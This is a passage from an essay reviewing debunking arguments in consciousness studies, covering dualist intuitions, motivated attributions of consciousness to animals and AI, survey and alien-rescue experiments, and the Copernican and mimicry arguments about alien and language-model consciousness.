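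Other philosophers trace the sense that pain isn't a brain state to our concepts. Christopher Hill, developing an idea of Thomas Nagel's, thinks that no amount of reasoning takes us from the concept of pain to the concept of a brain state, and that we wrongly infer from this that pain and the brain state could exist separately. Bogardus objects with an example in which he tells his readers that something is named Chomolungma, without saying what. Their new concept has no connection to their concept of Mount Everest, but it doesn't seem to them that Chomolungma is something other than Everest. They are undecided, and when they learn that it is another name for Everest, they accept this at once. People who know a great deal of neuroscience, by contrast, still feel that pain is something other than a brain state. Thomas Polger suggests that we don't know enough about what makes something a particular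 brain state, but his proposal meets the same difficulty, because ignorance would leave us as inclined to think that pain is a brain state as to think that it isn't.

Papineau's own proposal, from 2002, is that thinking about pain from the inside produces a faint version of pain, while thinking about nerve fibers doesn't. We notice that the scientific way of thinking leaves out the feeling, so we conclude that it must be about something else. Bogardus objects with an imagined case in which he overhears friends discussing someone's favorite color and names it Kevin, without knowing which color it is. Thinking of red brings a faint image of red to his mind and thinking of Kevin doesn't, but he has no impression that Kevin isn't red.

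### How good are these replies?

The floorboard reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody needs an intuition to know that pain isn't a matter of floorboards. Many empty houses have crooked floors, and people feel pain outdoors, far from any floorboards. Someone who stopped trusting the impression would still reach the same conclusion from this evidence. The evidence about pain and the brain doesn't support dualism in the same way. Anesthetics that act on nerve cells stop pain, and damage to particular parts of the brain changes what people feel. A dualist can explain these facts by saying that the brain produces experience, but they don't show that the two are distinct. A person who discounts the impression can therefore lose a lot of confidence in dualism while remaining just as sure that pain isn't a matter of floorboards.

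The reply about Chomolungma is much better. A system that fails to respond, or two unconnected concepts, should leave people undecided about whether pain and brain activity are the same. But the two seem positively different, and still do to people who have studied the evidence. Mazor gives the example of nausea, which people once considered a clear case of a feeling that science couldn't capture. After scientists traced nausea to specific cells in the brainstem, people still found whatever the cells didn't explain mysterious.

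A debunker therefore needs a theory in which the mind represents experience as something other than brain activity. Chalmers's robot would represent redness as a simple quality with no connection to physics, and in Graziano's theory the brain represents its own attention as a force without substance. To a creature with such a model of itself, pain would seem nonphysical. Reading about neuroscience wouldn't change the model, and the creature would have this impression whether or not dualism was true.

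Bogardus doesn't discuss accounts of this kind. He would ask for evidence that human brains work this way, and that evidence is incomplete. But a partly supported theory of the brain deserves more attention than the remark about the Prime Minister. Someone who thinks the theory has a 40% chance of being true should lose some confidence in dualism, and Bogardus's test for a defeater doesn't require them to lose all of it.

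Bogardus also doubts that anyone can refute dualism directly. Suppose Smith is 95% sure of dualism, and a physicalist gives her a valid argument with four independent premises, each of which she thinks is 90% likely. The chance that all four are true is about 66%, so she should suspect that one is false. He compares this to a clever proof that 2 = 1, which you can reject before you notice the step that divides by zero. But if Smith then accepts an explanation of her impression that lowers her confidence in dualism to 50%, the four premises together are more likely than dualism, and she should lean toward physicalism. So an undercutting argument that can't defeat dualism by itself may allow another argument to do so.

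### Papineau's separation

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, holds that consciousness exists and is physical, and that the impression that it isn't physical is false. He complains that Chalmers at first calls anyone who rejects the problem intuitions an illusionist, which groups people who think pain is a brain state with people who think there are no pains.

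Papineau also disagrees with the explanation Chalmers gave for many years, that consciousness puzzles people because nobody can deduce facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone. He points out that many other kinds of fact also seem to resist this sort of deduction without puzzling anyone. Some philosophers say that the mind is different in a deeper way, but others disagree, and ordinary people are unlikely to be reacting to a difference that experts can't agree on.

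He thinks that people are puzzled because they are already dualists. When they ask how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness, they assume that the brain and consciousness are two things, as fire and smoke are. H2O doesn't give rise to water, because H2O is water.

Many dualists would cite as evidence both the impression that pain isn't brain activity and the impression that no account of the brain explains why pain hurts. If Papineau is right, the first impression causes the second, so a dualist who cites both is counting the same evidence twice. An explanation of the first would also explain the second.

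Papineau still needs to explain why people are convinced dualists. He no longer relies only on the proposal about faint versions of pain, and thinks several causes may work together. *Is the Mystery an Illusion?* argues that the proposal predicts the impression in some cases where people don't have it, and fails to predict it in others where they are puzzled. Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, explains the impression in a way that is compatible with dualism and involves no fallacy. But if his explanation would apply equally well in a world where pain was physical, the impression is still no evidence that pain isn't physical.

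The belief that experience is not physical is more exposed than the belief that one is in pain. Being right about whether experience is physical would not have helped our ancestors, and most of the support for the belief comes from an impression that people might well have had even if experience were physical.

### Calling conscious what we want to protect

Few people seem to think that humans are the only conscious beings. Discover's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?* describes research in which people from several cultures broadly accepted that animals have mental lives. According to idw, a science news service, the researchers concluded that people mainly see thinking, not feeling, as separating them from other animals. The belief that only living things are conscious is probably more common. Mazor observes that most people deny that machines are conscious, even machines that say they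 are.

Mazor thinks people often attribute consciousness to beings because they want to protect them, even though they usually say the reverse, that they care about dogs because dogs can feel. His example is Descartes, whose view that animals are machines without experience conveniently excused people for eating them. Mazor thinks people today find it similarly comfortable to deny consciousness to AI.

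*Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations* (Mazor, 2026) extends the claim to scientists. Mazor takes the "marketplace" from the philosopher Daniel Williams. People can't believe something just because it would be pleasant, so they look for respectable reasons, and they give money, status or, in universities, publications and grants to those who supply them. Such a market needs customers who want a particular conclusion and sellers who aren't constrained by evidence. Consciousness science has both, because people want to think that they don't harm conscious beings, and nobody can measure whether a fish has experiences.

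Mazor's main example is a theory by the scientists Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel, which traces conscious vision to animals that moved onto land about 400 million years ago. On land, animals could see far enough to plan ahead, while planning was of little use in dark, murky water. The theory implies that most fish have no conscious visual experience. Mazor notes that this will offend few readers and please those who like seafood. He also points out that the recent wave of theories restricting consciousness to living things coincided with worries about how people would have to treat conscious AI.

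Mazor accepts that there may be good scientific reasons for these theories, and he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. But he predicts that the success of a theory of consciousness will depend largely on how well it justifies what people already do. A convenient theory can still be true, and some research has reached inconvenient conclusions. In 2021, for example, Birch and colleagues used findings about invertebrates such as octopuses and crabs, which people also eat, to argue for changing the animals' legal status.

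### Which comes first?

If Mazor is right, beliefs about who is conscious should go together with beliefs about who matters. Jaeger and Bosten (2026), in *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, surveyed 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, how much people thought a being mattered morally was most closely related to how much they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. But we would expect this result whether people protect the beings they think can feel or attribute feelings to the beings they protect.

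The connection is also looser than Mazor's slogan suggests. Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026), in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, asked 1,493 people direct questions, gave them moral dilemmas and had them judge a range of beings and things. Consciousness and moral status were strongly associated, but participants sometimes said that something mattered morally although it wasn't conscious, or that it was conscious but didn't matter. They would not have given these answers if they called conscious whatever they wanted to protect. Participants also fell into groups that decided in different ways, and their backgrounds partly predicted which group they were in, so the judge's own interests could still have some influence.

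The best evidence about the order comes from an experiment about imaginary aliens, on whom nobody had prior opinions. In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues gave 652 adults descriptions of pairs of alien species that differed in one or two respects. Participants chose whether to save ten aliens of one species or some number of the other from a fire, then rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100. If a participant saved the ten, the other group grew by one alien for the next participant, and otherwise it shrank by one. After about a hundred participants, its size settled around the point where people valued the two groups equally.

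In the second experiment, participants valued ten aliens that could tell apart very similar shades of red about as much as 16 that couldn't. They also rated the aliens with this ability as more conscious, although they had no reason to want that particular species to be conscious. So learning about a creature's abilities can change both how much people value it and how conscious they think it is.

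Participants also rated aliens about eight points more conscious if they hid after being caught stealing than if they stole but didn't hide. Yet they valued the lives of the two species about equally. This is hard to explain if people call something conscious because they want to protect it.

Another result fits Mazor's view better. People who saved the aliens with DNA like ours rated them as more conscious than the other species, while people who saved the others saw no difference. Participants gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. The researchers also tested this link in a preregistered experiment and found no evidence that people favored human-like biology because they took it as a sign of consciousness.

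Together with the meat studies, these results suggest that having something to lose distorts people's judgments about what is conscious. Someone who eats beef and denies that cows feel much therefore has a reason to ask whether they would think so if they didn't eat it. People with a stake in the answer may still have good evidence for their view, but they should identify it.

### Would it be odd if only we were conscious?

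Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, raise a similar doubt without asking why anyone holds the belief. Cosmologists assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that Earth is not in a special place in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober apply this reasoning to consciousness. They assume that beings capable of complex goals, communication and cooperation have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If only humans had experiences, the others would merely seem to love one another and enjoy their poetry, and humans would be specially lucky for no apparent reason.

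One objection is that everything is special in some way. Any hand of five cards is as unlikely as any other, but only some hands make people suspect cheating. Schwitzgebel and Pober compare being the only conscious species to drawing a royal flush, because consciousness matters so much to us. You would be dismayed to learn that you would never be conscious again, but not that you would never again weigh exactly what you weigh now. Pautz's identity theorist, who thinks silicon creatures with different inner states lack nothing of value, would disagree. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that if aliens have some other property that makes their lives equally valuable, the principle can cover that property too.

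Schwitzgebel and Pober think we should see ourselves as an outsider would. An alien who observed humans and a thousand other sophisticated species would have no reason to single us out as the conscious ones. This is their answer to the objection that our being conscious is not a matter of luck, since only a conscious being could consciously wonder about its luck. On that objection, we are like a person who receives a letter sent only to lottery winners and so should not be surprised to have won.

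This shows at most that we aren't extremely special, since we would have been only a little lucky if one species in ten were conscious. They add that there should then be some striking difference between the conscious species and the rest. Until we find one, we should assume that sophisticated aliens are conscious, though we could reconsider if we found, for example, that their heads were solid wood. They extend the argument to simpler life, so that animals elsewhere are probably conscious if similarly complex animals on Earth are.

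Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument gives evidence against the belief that only humans are conscious, whereas Mazor's account only weakens the grounds for it. The belief that only *living* things are conscious is harder to challenge with their argument, because aliens that evolved would be alive. However, Schwitzgebel and Pober also assume by default that sophisticated alien machines, such as probes that explore and repair themselves, are conscious. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* uses their argument to conclude that very different materials can support consciousness, which counts against the view that it requires biology like ours.

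### Why imitations are different

They don't make this assumption about machines built to imitate us. Viceroy butterflies evolved to look like monarchs, which are toxic, because predators avoid monarchs, not because of any poison in the viceroys. A bird that sees orange and black wings normally has evidence of poison, but it has much less if it knows there are viceroys around.

A toy that says "hello" has the same structure. People usually say the word to greet someone, but the toy says it because its designer expected children to hear it as a greeting. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are imitations of this kind, since their initial training rewards them only for matching human writing. If people had written different things about the same world, a model at that stage would produce different text.

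Children also copy adults when they learn to talk, but a child who points at a dog and says "dog" is usually reporting what they see, and a child who cries is usually unhappy.

The imitation argument undercuts the inference from a model's words to its feelings. If a model would describe sadness in a human way whether or not it felt sad, its description can't settle whether it does, and Schwitzgebel and Pober don't conclude that it feels nothing. An imitator may even acquire the feature it imitates, since the easiest way to act for years as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. Schwitzgebel and Pober also note that later training rewards models for correct answers and for reaching goals, so current models are not pure imitators. If developers someday train models mainly through direct contact with the world, the argument will no longer apply to those models.

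An alien and a robot could therefore behave in the same way and deserve different verdicts about whether they are conscious, if their behavior has different explanations. This isn't prejudice against machines, since a living alien that had evolved to imitate conscious beings would get no benefit of the doubt either.

### Seeing minds everywhere

The imitation argument is a debunking argument against a generous belief, and generous beliefs about animals face similar arguments. People can see minds where there are none, as the jumpy animal sees predators. The fast system that Fiala, Arico and Nichols describe would lead people to see a mind in anything with eyes that seemed to respond to them, including puppets, cartoons and dogs. Someone who concludes that an app is sad from its sad animated face would have reached the same conclusion whether or not the app felt anything.

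The same system could also make people overlook consciousness. If it responds to eyes and lively movement, it will respond weakly to a mussel, whether or not mussels feel anything. People also have motives both to deny feelings and to attribute them. Meat-eaters benefit from thinking that cows feel little, and on Mazor's signalling account, people who want to seem kind benefit from sounding concerned about the feelings of others. So a critic who dismisses the belief that fish are unconscious because people eat them can't then treat sympathy for fish as evidence that they are conscious.

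Someone who discounts both kinds of belief still has evidence to consider. The alien experiment borrowed some of its descriptions from research on animals, including work on whether rats will put up with discomfort from cold to get a drink they like. An animal that makes such trade-offs gives some evidence that both things matter to it, whether or not it has an expressive face. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether the rat also feels the cold. But the rat isn't copying anyone, whereas a language model that says it would endure the cold for a sweeter drink has learned from the writing of people who know what cold feels like.
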